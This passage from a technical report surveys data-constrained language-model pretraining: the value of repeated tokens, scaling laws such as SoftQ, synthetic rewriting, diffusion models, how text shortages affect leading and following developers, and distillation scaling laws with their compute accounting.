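Fitting a formula is an indirect way to value a repeated token, and small errors in the fitted loss become large errors in the value. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value directly. For each repeated run, they found how many fresh tokens a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss in one epoch. They then divided the fresh tokens gained by the number of repeated tokens to get the average value of a repeat. Their main grid had models of 23 to 361 million parameters, trained for 1 to 16 epochs at 5 to 300 tokens per parameter.

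Tokens in the second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens, in line with the earlier work. After that, the value depended on the token ratio. Over eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 of a fresh one at 300 tokens per parameter, but nothing, or less than nothing, at 5. The average fell to one half at roughly

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs,

which is between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and between ten and eleven at 300. With R* at 15, the effective-data formula would put that point at 25 epochs regardless of the token ratio.

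About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check had a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. No effective-data formula can produce that result. The extra loss compared with fresh text followed

0.0203 × (R × N/U)^1.07 bits per byte.

The exponent is close to 1, so this is nearly the one-constant penalty of Lovelace and colleagues. It also comes from a different optimiser, tokenizer and text collection. The agreement on R × N/U is the best-supported result in this literature, but the size of the penalty is less settled. At about four bytes per token, 0.0203 bits per byte is 0.056 nats per token, more than twice Lovelace and colleagues' P. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, which may explain the larger value. But the same penalty fitted to Muennighoff and Rush's runs has a P of 0.003.

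The spacing of the repeats matters too. When Chai and Xiong repeated each block of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the blocks within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte.

### SoftQ: the best loss a fixed text allows

A developer with plenty of compute and little text may want to know the lowest loss it can reach with any number of epochs. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 or 400 million unique tokens. For each combination, they searched for the best number of epochs, weight decay and learning rate.

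Repeating the data helped considerably at this scale. Trained on 100 million tokens, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had a loss of 5.30 after one epoch and 3.34 with the best settings, which included 16 epochs and a weight decay of 3.2.

As in Videau and colleagues' analysis, the size and data penalties didn't simply add up. Going from 100 to 400 million unique tokens helped larger models more, since small ones couldn't make full use of the extra text. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a law called SoftQ, in which the two penalties interact:

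L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

The constant ρ controls how sharply the bottleneck shifts from model size to text. The outer exponent has the same role as k in the Skaling law. The epoch count doesn't appear because the law assumes the developer has already chosen the best number of epochs.

SoftQ's typical error on the 20 results was 0.008 nats, compared with 0.027 for the Chinchilla form and 0.023 for the effective-data law. When all three were fitted only to the three smaller amounts of text, SoftQ's error in predicting the losses at 400 million tokens was 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 and 0.033 for the other two. SoftQ also fitted a separate set of published runs best.

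For an infinitely large model, the fitted law gives a loss of 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125, with U in billions of tokens. At 100 million tokens this is 3.31 nats, only about 0.04 below the 1.4-billion-parameter model's average, so more compute could hardly have improved that model without more text or a different training method. Chai and Xiong found a stricter limit without weight decay. For 500 million unique tokens, their fitted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and any additional compute within the range they studied raises it.

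### When only part of the text is scarce

Developers often have plenty of general web text but little in a particular language or subject. They can repeat the scarce text and use new text for the rest. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, tested this in over 2,000 experiments with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main series, they mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with unlimited English and measured the loss on German. The best number of passes over the German text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20.

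Their law uses a combined amount of effective data:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D + τ × T′.

Here h is the share of training tokens from the scarce source, T′ is the effective-data formula applied to that source, and τ is the value of a token from that source relative to a general one. T′ has a ceiling, but the first term keeps growing because general text never repeats. Sedova and colleagues conclude that the fresh text also reduces overfitting.

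They found that a developer can do better by loosening the criteria for the scarce source than by repeating it more. In one experiment, they trained on the top 1% of web documents by quality score, supplemented with unfiltered text. The best loss after 30 billion training tokens was 2.80. Replacing the top 1% with documents between the 90th and 99th percentiles lowered it to 2.33, because that larger set needed less repetition.

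In Chai and Xiong's mixtures, repeated text always gave a higher loss than the same amount of fresh text from the same source, but the difference was only about a quarter of what their formula for repeating a whole collection implies.

Studies disagree about which sources tolerate repetition best. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, mixed general web text with code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text. Mathematics did best with about five passes and the other sources with fewer. Sources with a lower final loss tolerated more repetition, with a correlation of −0.94. Chai and Xiong, by contrast, found that more predictable sources tolerated less. After 16 epochs, the loss on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books hadn't risen. Chai and Xiong repeated the whole collection and judged predictability from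 token frequencies, so the two results may reflect different effects. Either way, a developer can't safely apply one epoch limit to every source.

### Do larger models tolerate fewer repeats?

The answer depends on whether the amount of unique text grows with the model. Lovelace and colleagues' one-constant law shows why. Setting its derivative with respect to R to zero gives the number of epochs with the lowest loss:

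(1 + R)^(1+β) = β × B × U^(1−β) / (P × N).

With their fitted β of 0.43, the best number of epochs falls as N^−0.7 if U is fixed, but only as N^−0.3 if U grows in proportion to N.

Experiments agree on the direction when U is fixed, but disagree when U grows with N. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) used a scarce source of 100 million tokens, which always made up 80% of the training text. Li and colleagues kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters constant, at over 100, and made the unique scarce text a fixed share of the training tokens, so U grew with N.

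| Study | Fixed as models grow | Parameters | Passes with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion unique tokens | 127 million to 2 billion | Falls from 15.3 to 3.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | 100 million unique tokens | 72 million to 1.4 billion | Falls from 32 to 16 |
| Wang and Kanamori, medical abstracts | 100 million scarce tokens | 200 to 520 million | Falls from 12 to 8 |
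| Chai and Xiong, web text | 2.5 unique tokens per parameter | 23 million to 1.2 billion | Stays between 3.7 and 4.4 |
| Chai and Xiong, computer code | 2.5 unique tokens per parameter | 23 million to 1.2 billion | Falls from 3.1 to 2.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Training tokens per parameter and share of unique scarce text | Several sizes | Rises slightly |

A large model therefore tolerates less repetition than a small one trained on the same text, so the best number of passes for a small model can be too many for a large one. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, Wang and Kanamori found that 16 passes beat 8 for a model with 50 million parameters. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 nats lower than 16, with half the training tokens.

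When unique text grows with the model, the best number of passes depends only weakly on model size, and the direction of the trend is uncertain. The correlation between the two was only 0.40 in Li and colleagues' experiments. Sedova and colleagues report that larger models prefer fewer passes, but they too trained for about 100 tokens per parameter, so their larger models had longer runs. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter model. If both figures refer to full-length runs, the best number of passes over the German text was nearly the same for both models, at about 19 and 20.

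Larger models overfit sooner, but Sedova and colleagues' larger models always reached a lower loss than smaller ones before it began to rise. Consistent with this, Lovelace and colleagues recommend that a developer with ample compute and a fixed amount of text train a larger model for fewer epochs. Chai and Xiong instead recommend increasing model size and epochs together until the loss stops falling. They attribute the disagreement to the range of tokens per parameter tested, because their grid excludes models trained on fewer than 5 tokens per parameter, where Lovelace and colleagues' recommendation applies.

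### Duplicates that only a capable model recognises

All these laws treat U as a property of the text. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, argue that it also depends on the model. They translated 1,000 educational web pages into Chinese, French and German, and compared how training on each page and on its translations would change a model's parameters. In weak models, the changes from a page and its translation were no more alike than those from two unrelated English pages, but in stronger models they were in similar directions. A capable model may therefore learn little from a document whose content it has already seen in other words.

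Such near-repeats also become more common as a collection grows. Kazdan and colleagues measured how closely each document in a collection of about 190 million resembled its nearest neighbour in meaning. The similarity rose at a steady rate up to about a million documents and much faster beyond 10 million. The acceleration began at a tenth of the size in a collection of synthetic text.

To measure the effect on loss, they trained compute-optimal models of 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. They fitted

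L = L_fresh × (1 + a × C^b / K^g),

where L_fresh is the loss with practically no repetition, K is the number of unique documents, and a, b and g are fitted constants. The mean error was 0.8%. Small models followed the ordinary scaling law even with small pools, while larger ones had rapidly growing penalties. A developer that extrapolated from the small runs would have had no warning.

This experiment used exact repeats because models large enough to recognise paraphrases were too expensive to train, so it doesn't show how much near-duplicates raise the loss. The penalty may also have grown rapidly for reasons unrelated to meaning. The larger models in the series trained on more tokens, so they made more passes over the same pool, and they had more parameters per unique token. Lovelace and colleagues' penalty rises steeply under those conditions too. The comparison of translated pages is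 better evidence that U shrinks as models improve, but nobody has yet measured by how much at the scale of a leading developer.

### How repetition bends the curve

A developer with a fixed amount of text makes more passes over it as its compute grows, so repetition, unlike overtraining by a constant factor, changes the slope of the curve.

Suppose a developer has 1.36 trillion unique tokens, just enough for the follower in the running example to train for one epoch. The table shows the reducible loss as compute grows, using the refitted Chinchilla constants and the usual compute-optimal split. The effective-data column sets R* to 15 and omits the discount on parameters. The last two columns use Lovelace and colleagues' one-constant penalty, first with P fitted to Muennighoff and Rush's runs, then with P fitted to Lovelace and colleagues' own runs.

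| Training compute (FLOP) | Epochs | Unlimited fresh text | Effective data | Penalty, P = 0.003 | Penalty, P = 0.023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23 | 1 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| 6 × 10^24 | 3.1 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.112 |
| 6 × 10^25 | 9.4 | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.083 | 0.181 |

With fresh text, the exponent is 0.178 for both tenfold increases in compute. Under the effective-data formula, it is 0.175 for the first increase and 0.163 for the second. With the smaller penalty, it drops from 0.174 to 0.10. With the larger penalty, the model is worse after the second increase than the one trained for a single epoch with a hundredth of the compute.

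The bottom row is a long extrapolation, since the models in Lovelace and colleagues' fitted runs had at most about 1 billion parameters and this one would have 780 billion. A real developer would also avoid the worst outcomes by changing the split, raising weight decay, using spare compute to stretch its text, or stopping earlier. But repetition still matters in the two milder columns, where a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP has a compute-equivalent of 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP under the effective-data formula and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP with the smaller penalty.

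The same tenfold advantage in compute can therefore be worth very different amounts, depending on how many passes each developer has already made over its text. An exponent fitted to runs of one to three epochs barely shows this difference, because three of the four columns are almost identical over that range.

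## Does a shortage of text hold back the leader or the follower?

The number of tokens in a compute-optimal run grows roughly as the square root of its compute. If two developers draw on the same stock of text, the one with more compute runs short first, and the shortage narrows its lead. How much it narrows depends on what a developer can still learn from text it has already used. If the developers have different stocks, a shortage can widen the lead instead.

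### One stock and one pass

Suppose the leader and the follower in the running example share a stock of 1.36 trillion unique tokens, just enough for the follower, and train for one pass. The leader would like 4.2 trillion, and can only put its spare compute into a larger model. That lowers its size penalty but leaves its data penalty at 0.076 nats, the same as the follower's. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the results are:

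| Compute relative to the follower | Parameters | Reducible loss (nats) | Gap to the follower (nats) | Compute-equivalent relative to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 billion | 0.156 | – | 1 |
| 10 | 740 billion | 0.112 | 0.044 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 7.4 trillion | 0.092 | 0.064 | 19 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.076 | 0.080 | 57 |

With unlimited fresh text, the gap in loss would be 0.053 nats for a tenfold lead in compute and 0.087 nats for a hundredfold lead. A shortage of text therefore leaves most of a tenfold lead intact but reduces a hundredfold lead to the equivalent of about 19-fold.

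The ceiling of 57 doesn't depend on the size of the stock, provided that the follower's compute-optimal run just uses it up. In that case the data penalty is a fixed share of the follower's reducible loss, and the ceiling is

(1 + β/α)^(1/γ).

The original Chinchilla constants give a ceiling of 51, and the Skaling law fitted to the Farseer runs gives about 90. If the stock is larger than the follower needs, the ceiling rises about fourfold for each doubling of the stock.

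### How far repetition moves the ceiling

A real leader would train on its text more than once. The next table assumes that the leader chooses the best model size and number of passes over the text at each level of compute. The first results use the effective-data formula with R* at 15, and the rest use Lovelace and colleagues' overfitting penalty with the two values of P used earlier. The entries are again compute-equivalents relative to the follower.

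| Compute relative to the follower | One pass | Effective data | Penalty, P = 0.003 | Penalty, P = 0.023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 19 | 81 | 35 | 19 |
| Unlimited | 57 | 17,000 | 57 | 57 |

For a tenfold lead, about three passes over the text restore almost the whole advantage in two of the three versions. For a hundredfold lead, their results differ widely. Under the effective-data formula, endless repetition makes the stock of text as useful as one 16 times its size, which raises the ceiling to about 17,000. Under the overfitting penalty, repetition helps at moderate compute but leaves the ceiling unchanged, because each extra pass harms an enormous model more than a small one.

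*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives an intermediate answer. It fits a version of the effective-data formula in which the maximum gain from repetition depends on model size and the amount of text. For 1.36 trillion tokens, the fitted constants imply that unlimited repetition adds the equivalent of only 0.6 times the original text, which puts the ceiling at about 150. But the largest model in the study had 600 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation. The paper also finds that repeated tokens lose value as the number of fresh tokens per parameter rises. Chai and Xiong measured the opposite, and they attribute the disagreement to Qin and colleagues' reliance on a fitted law.

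### How much usable text is there?

In the best-known estimate, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure counts only text good enough for training and allows for training on it several times. They gave an 80% chance that language models would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

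Their earlier paper, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Two findings then raised the estimated stock. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which multiplied the estimate by five. Evidence that models can learn from repeated text multiplied it by another two to five. The stock of usable text therefore depends partly on technique, and the estimate made in 2024 may also be revised upward.

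No newer estimate seems to have replaced it. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, still cites Epoch AI's estimate that good public text will run out between 2026 and 2032. It also cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which warns that high-quality language data is finite and could limit further progress.

The date when developers use up the stock of text depends heavily on overtraining. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock would support a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which they expected in 2028. They expected developers to use up the stock by 2027 with fivefold overtraining, and by 2025 with hundredfold overtraining. When a model is overtrained by a factor of m, the number of tokens at a given compute grows as √m, so the compute at which a run exhausts the stock is roughly inversely proportional to m, or about 5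 × 10^26 FLOP for m = 100.

No published run has come near 300 trillion tokens. The largest among the open models listed earlier, Alibaba's Qwen3 in 2025, used 36 trillion. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 4-fold a year in pretraining compute and only 3% a year in web text. At that rate of compute growth, the tokens used in a run double every year if the overtraining factor stays the same. A developer at 36 trillion tokens in 2025 would reach 300 trillion in about three years, and one with a tenth of its compute would get there about 20 months later. So even if both face the same limit, the follower avoids it only temporarily unless its compute stops growing.

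### Spending spare compute on regularisation and ensembles

A developer with a fixed amount of text can still use more compute to train on it in a better way. Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go with fixed text and unlimited compute. In their main experiments, they trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. Under ordinary settings, making more passes over the text or adding parameters eventually raised the loss, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one.

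Their first remedy was stronger weight decay. The best value for the larger models was over 30 times the usual 0.1. When they tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 nats. With the ordinary recipe, the loss never fell below about 3.75.

Their second remedy was an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same text. The members differ only in their random starting values and the order of their data. To predict a token, the ensemble averages the members' logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical explanation that a single model tends to learn only one of several features that would each predict the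 answer, while different members learn different ones. Members worked best when they were more overfitted than the best single model, with about twice as many passes over the text and half the weight decay.

To express these gains as data, they estimated how much more text the ordinary recipe would need to reach the same loss:

| Method, on 200 million tokens | Data efficiency |
|---|---|
| One 1.4-billion-parameter model, strong weight decay | 2.09 |
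| The same recipe, extrapolated to unlimited size | 2.29 |
| Five 1.4-billion-parameter models | 3.75 |
| Unlimited number and size of models, extrapolated | 5.17 |

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one member. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues sampled text from an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models and trained a single 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of that text and the real text. The student had a loss of 3.36, against 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over that model. A student trained on the output of just one 300-million-parameter model also had a lower loss than its teacher. A developer can therefore distill this way without any outside model.

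These gains would matter a great deal to a leader short of text, because under the refitted law, 3.75 times as much usable text raises the ceiling on its advantage about 15-fold. But by the 6ND rule, the five-model ensemble used about 11,000 times as much compute as a compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens, and even the single large model used about 1,100 times as much. A tenfold compute lead is too small for either, and the leader would do better to use its spare compute for a few extra passes over the text.

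The scale is also small. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the follower's stock in the running example is 850 times larger. The fitted curves for the different recipes had nearly the same exponents, which suggests that the gain in data efficiency stays constant as the amount of data grows. A test on an existing model, Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, gives some support at a larger scale. Kim and colleagues trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings.

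A developer can also use spare compute to let a model consult the text again after training. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 10 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, when it could look up passages from pretraining data and use extra compute to read them. Ordinary training evidently doesn't extract all the useful information in the text. However, this gain doesn't appear in pretraining loss, and it requires more compute for every answer.

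### Diffusion models and many epochs

A diffusion language model learns by filling in randomly hidden tokens, using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. Each pass over a document hides different tokens, so the model gets a new prediction task from the same text. This makes the method attractive to a developer with a lot of compute but little text.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling laws to diffusion language models in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*. In a single pass over the data, these models need 2 to 5 times as much data as ordinary ones at the same compute, but they tolerate far more repetition. The number of passes before the loss starts to rise scales as U^0.39/N^0.55, where U is the number of unique tokens and N is the number of parameters. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion unique tokens, that is about 1,100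 passes.

That last figure measures tolerance for repetition, not how much the model still learns on the thousandth pass. It is also an extrapolation, since such a run would process over a quadrillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, the run would use 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, eleven times the leader's budget, on a model 1/24 the size of the leader's compute-optimal one.

Diffusion models' advantage over ordinary models may come mostly from comparisons in which the ordinary models had too little weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained both kinds on 100 million tokens. At 257 million parameters and with the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. Strong weight decay lowered the diffusion model's loss to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so this small difference doesn't show that the ordinary model is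 better. The two kinds were also comparable at the other two sizes tested.

Random masking still helps on its own. When Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token from both the clean text and a partly masked copy, the loss fell at all five model sizes, even with strong weight decay. They estimate that the gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. A developer can get this benefit and keep the ordinary architecture, but each batch needs a second forward pass.

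### Synthetic text as a substitute

A developer short of text can also have a language model rewrite the available documents, for instance as tutorials or lists of questions and answers, and train on the rewrites as well. If the rewriting model was trained on a much larger collection, its output adds information that the scarce text lacks, and some of the gain comes from distillation. The next section covers text generated by a rival's model.

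In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used such an outside model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rephrase 200 million tokens of web text up to 32 times over. A 300-million-parameter model trained only on real text would need 1.48 times as much of it to match the loss of one trained on the mixture of real and rephrased text. This gain levelled off at around 32 versions. Joining all versions of a document into one long text, with the original last, raised the figure to 1.64. Inserting generated explanations between the parts of the original raised it to 1.80, with less sign of levelling off.

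*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* provides the cleanest test of whether rewriting helps without outside knowledge. The researchers limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of educational web pages. For each target model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on those pages, taught it to follow rewriting instructions using 1,000 example documents from a stronger model, and had it rewrite the collection. They counted the compute used for rewriting toward the compute budget. Mixtures containing rewrites beat repeating the natural text alone at all four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters.

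The best share of rewrites rose with compute. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it was 13% when the budget was enough for 3 passes over the natural text and 71% when it was enough for 24. But by then extra compute helped little, and raising the budget from 21 passes to 24 lowered the best loss by only about 0.4%. The budget also excluded the rewriter's own pretraining, and rewriting helped less when the natural text came from another collection.

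Qin and colleagues are more pessimistic about paraphrasing for larger models. They tested paraphrases written by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. By their fitted constants, for a 7-billion-parameter model with 20 fresh tokens per parameter, unlimited paraphrasing is worth only as much as 3% more fresh text, while unlimited repetition is worth about 150% more.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws* offers a counterexample, a 22-billion-parameter model trained with 10^22 FLOP on 32% rewrites. Its average loss was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for the same model trained on natural text alone. Natural text was plentiful in this experiment, though, and the breakdown by source also weakens the counterexample. A third of the improvement comes from computer code, which was plentiful in the rewriter's training data and mostly missing from the educational web pages. On Wikipedia text the loss fell only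 from 0.726 to 0.716, and on general English web pages it didn't fall at all. These differences fit the view that rewriting transfers knowledge from the rewriter but does little to improve a large model on text it already has. For a leader without a stronger model to learn from, synthetic text is then likely to make up for only part of the shortage.

### When the developers do not share one stock

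So far we have assumed that both developers have the same text. If the leader has more, a shortage hurts the follower more than the leader only if the ratio of their stocks is larger than the ratio of their needs. In the running example, the leader needs about three times as many tokens as the follower. If it also has three times as many unique tokens, both developers make the same number of passes over their text, and their relative position hardly changes.

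A larger difference in available text matters, but the follower can partly make up for it by repeating text. Suppose the leader has all the text it needs, while the follower has only 136 billion tokens, a tenth of what it needs. At the usual split, the follower makes ten passes over its text, and its compute-equivalent falls to 77% of its actual compute under the effective-data formula, or 61% with the smaller overfitting penalty. The leader's tenfold advantage then becomes 13-fold or 17-fold.

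A leader can get more text in several ways, one of which is to buy it. A July 2026 report by 钛媒体, *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, describes AI companies buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, with booksellers' sales rising fivefold within months. At 80,000 words a book, a million different titles would hold about 100 billion tokens. That is 7% of the stock in the example and a negligible part of 300 trillion, so books matter more for quality than for quantity. 姚 describes a growing market for ready-made specialist datasets, led by firms such as Snorkel AI, whose valuation has passed $3.5 billion. Money helps a leader get this data, but a vendor can sell the same data to the follower unless the leader pays for exclusive rights.

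Private text is a larger potential source. A developer with more users collects more conversations, which it can train on if its terms allow, although its own model generated much of that text. Villalobos and colleagues doubted in 2024 that developers would use private messages at scale, because of legal obstacles and because the messages are split among competing platforms. That split would favour a leader that owns a large platform.

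*China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that Beijing has a plan for 2028 to build national AI datasets. Chinese developers can train on English pages too, so the shortage of Chinese text limits their models' Chinese more than their general ability. They can also repeat the Chinese text many times if the rest of the training data is fresh, as in Sedova and colleagues' experiments with German.

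Developers may differ more in how well they select text than in their access to it. Patel and Han trained small models using the public datasets and model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. The improvement in data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in models was worth a 3.7-fold increase. The follower can use those public datasets too, but a leader's private filtering methods might be worth a similar multiple. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity for text of mixed quality.

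Generating synthetic text also takes compute. *Rewriting Scaling Laws* puts this at 4 operations per rewriter parameter for each token, half for reading the original and half for writing the new version. Filling the gap between 1.36 and 4.2 trillion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter rewriter would take 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 1.5% of the leader's training compute but 15% of the follower's.

Finally, a follower that overtrains about nine times as heavily as the leader needs as many tokens, even with a tenth of the compute. A follower that builds small models for phones could therefore run out of fresh text first. But small models tolerate repetition well, so the shortage is less serious than it looks. With m = 100, the follower would train a 7.4-billion-parameter model on 13.6 trillion tokens, or ten passes over the shared stock. This repetition would reduce its compute-equivalent by about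 8% under the effective-data formula, and by well under 1% under the smaller overfitting penalty.

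## Can distillation put a follower below its own curve?

A follower that rewrites its text with someone else's model already learns something its own data doesn't contain. It can also train directly on the outputs of a leader's model. If this works well enough, the follower reaches a lower loss than its own compute predicts, and the chip ratio overstates the leader's advantage. The size of the effect depends on what the follower can get from the leader's model and who pays for that model's computation.

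### Full probabilities and sampled text

In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position is the one token that came next. A teacher model instead gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and in the original form of distillation the student learns to match the whole list. For one position, the student minimises

−Σ p(a) × ln q(a),

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token a, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The sum is lowest when the two lists are identical. After "She poured the milk into the", a web page supplies a single word, perhaps "bowl". The teacher's list also gives some weight to "glass", "jug" and "pan", which the student could otherwise learn only from many similar sentences.

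In the other form, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it as ordinary text. Each token is then a single draw from the teacher's probabilities. The draws average out to those probabilities over enough text, but they give a much noisier signal than the full list. The teacher's text also differs from the human-written text that pretraining loss is measured on, because a commercial model answers prompts in the style its developer has trained into it.

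An outside developer usually gets only sampled text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the original form of distillation is impossible through an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a company's model, because APIs don't reveal the necessary probabilities. Anyone can run an open-weight teacher and read the full list of probabilities, but the leaders' best models are closed.

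### A scaling law for distillation

The most thorough measurements are in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), where students learned only from a teacher's full probabilities, on text the teacher hadn't seen. The teachers and students had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. One set of runs distilled six teachers, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, into students of many sizes at fixed compute budgets. Another kept the students fixed and varied how each teacher's compute was split between size and data.

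A teacher's size and training tokens turned out to matter only through the teacher's loss. The law therefore needs three inputs: the student's parameters N_S, the number of distillation tokens D_S, and the teacher's loss L_T. It gives the student's loss as

L_S = L_T + W × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′,

with

W = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁ × f₁).

L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens. Busbridge and colleagues calculate it from a law of the same form as the Skaling law, with an irreducible loss of 1.22 and an outer exponent of 0.452. The other symbols are constants fitted to 697 runs. The predictions are within about 1% of the measured losses.

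The first term is the loss of a student that copies its teacher perfectly, and the second is the loss added by imperfect copying. W makes the second term depend on how the two models compare. When the teacher is no better than the student would have been alone, the student copies it easily and W is small. As L_T falls below L₀, W rises because the student can't match the teacher. With the fitted constants, the number of distillation tokens affects the student's loss almost entirely through L₀, since the B′ term is tiny.

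Because the first term falls and the second rises as the teacher improves, a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. For a student with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the fitted constants give a loss of 2.32 with a teacher whose own loss is 2.2, and 2.28 with a teacher at 2.0. The student's loss is lowest, at 2.25, with a teacher at about 1.7, and rises to 2.29 with a teacher at 1.5. The results for teachers at 1.7 and 1.5 are extrapolations, since no teacher in the experiments could have had a loss much below 1.9, but Busbridge and colleagues did observe the reversal in real students.

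They explain it with a simplified model in which teacher and student each combine a limited number of basic patterns, with a cap on the total weight each can give them. A teacher with more patterns than the student puts some of its weight on patterns the student can't represent, which leaves less for the ones the student can. The student then copies a weakened version of the part it could have learned well. They found the same U-shaped curve in small networks trained on an artificial puzzle, both when they enlarged the teacher and when they only trained it for longer. The gap is therefore in learning ability, which depends on more than size.

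### When does distillation beat ordinary pretraining?

If a good teacher already exists, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary pretraining up to some amount of student compute, which grows with the student's size. Beyond that, the student would have done as well or better with plain text, because a fixed teacher's errors limit how much the student can learn from it. For a teacher with 7.75 billion parameters trained on 155 billion tokens, the fitted constants imply a crossover at roughly 0.3 trillion tokens (about 3 × 10^20 FLOP) for a student with 198 million parameters, and roughly 2 trillion tokens (about 10^22 FLOP) for one with 1 billion. The estimate for the larger student lies well outside the data, and the two curves are so close there that it could easily be off by a factor of two.

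Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer must train the teacher for a single student, ordinary pretraining reaches a lower loss than distillation for the same total compute. This held at every student size, except at very large compute budgets, where the two methods did equally well. They think this should be expected, since otherwise a developer could beat direct training on the data by training another model first.

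### One student under three accounts of compute

The student with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens shows how much the accounting matters. Ordinary pretraining would give it a loss of 2.37. Distillation from the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher gives 2.28, a compute-equivalent of 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP under the law for ordinary pretraining. That figure doesn't depend on who pays for what. The amount of compute to set against it does:

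- Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule.
- Running the teacher over the student's text to get its probabilities takes 2 operations per teacher parameter and token, or 3.1 × 10^20.
- Training the teacher took 7.2 × 10^21.

| Compute charged to the student | Total (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent relative to the total | Loss of an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model with that total |
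|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 | 2.37 |
| A hundredth of the teacher's costs as well | 2.0 × 10^20 | 1.6 | 2.33 |
| All of the teacher's costs as well | 7.6 × 10^21 | 0.04 | 2.14 |

The student seems to be well below the curve on the first account but is far above it on the last, where the same compute would have trained an ordinary model of the same size to a much lower loss. Distillation saves compute overall once about 41 students share the teacher. This assumes that they all train on the same stored probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues put the full list of probabilities at 129 kilobytes per token, so 20 billion tokens would need about 2.6 petabytes.

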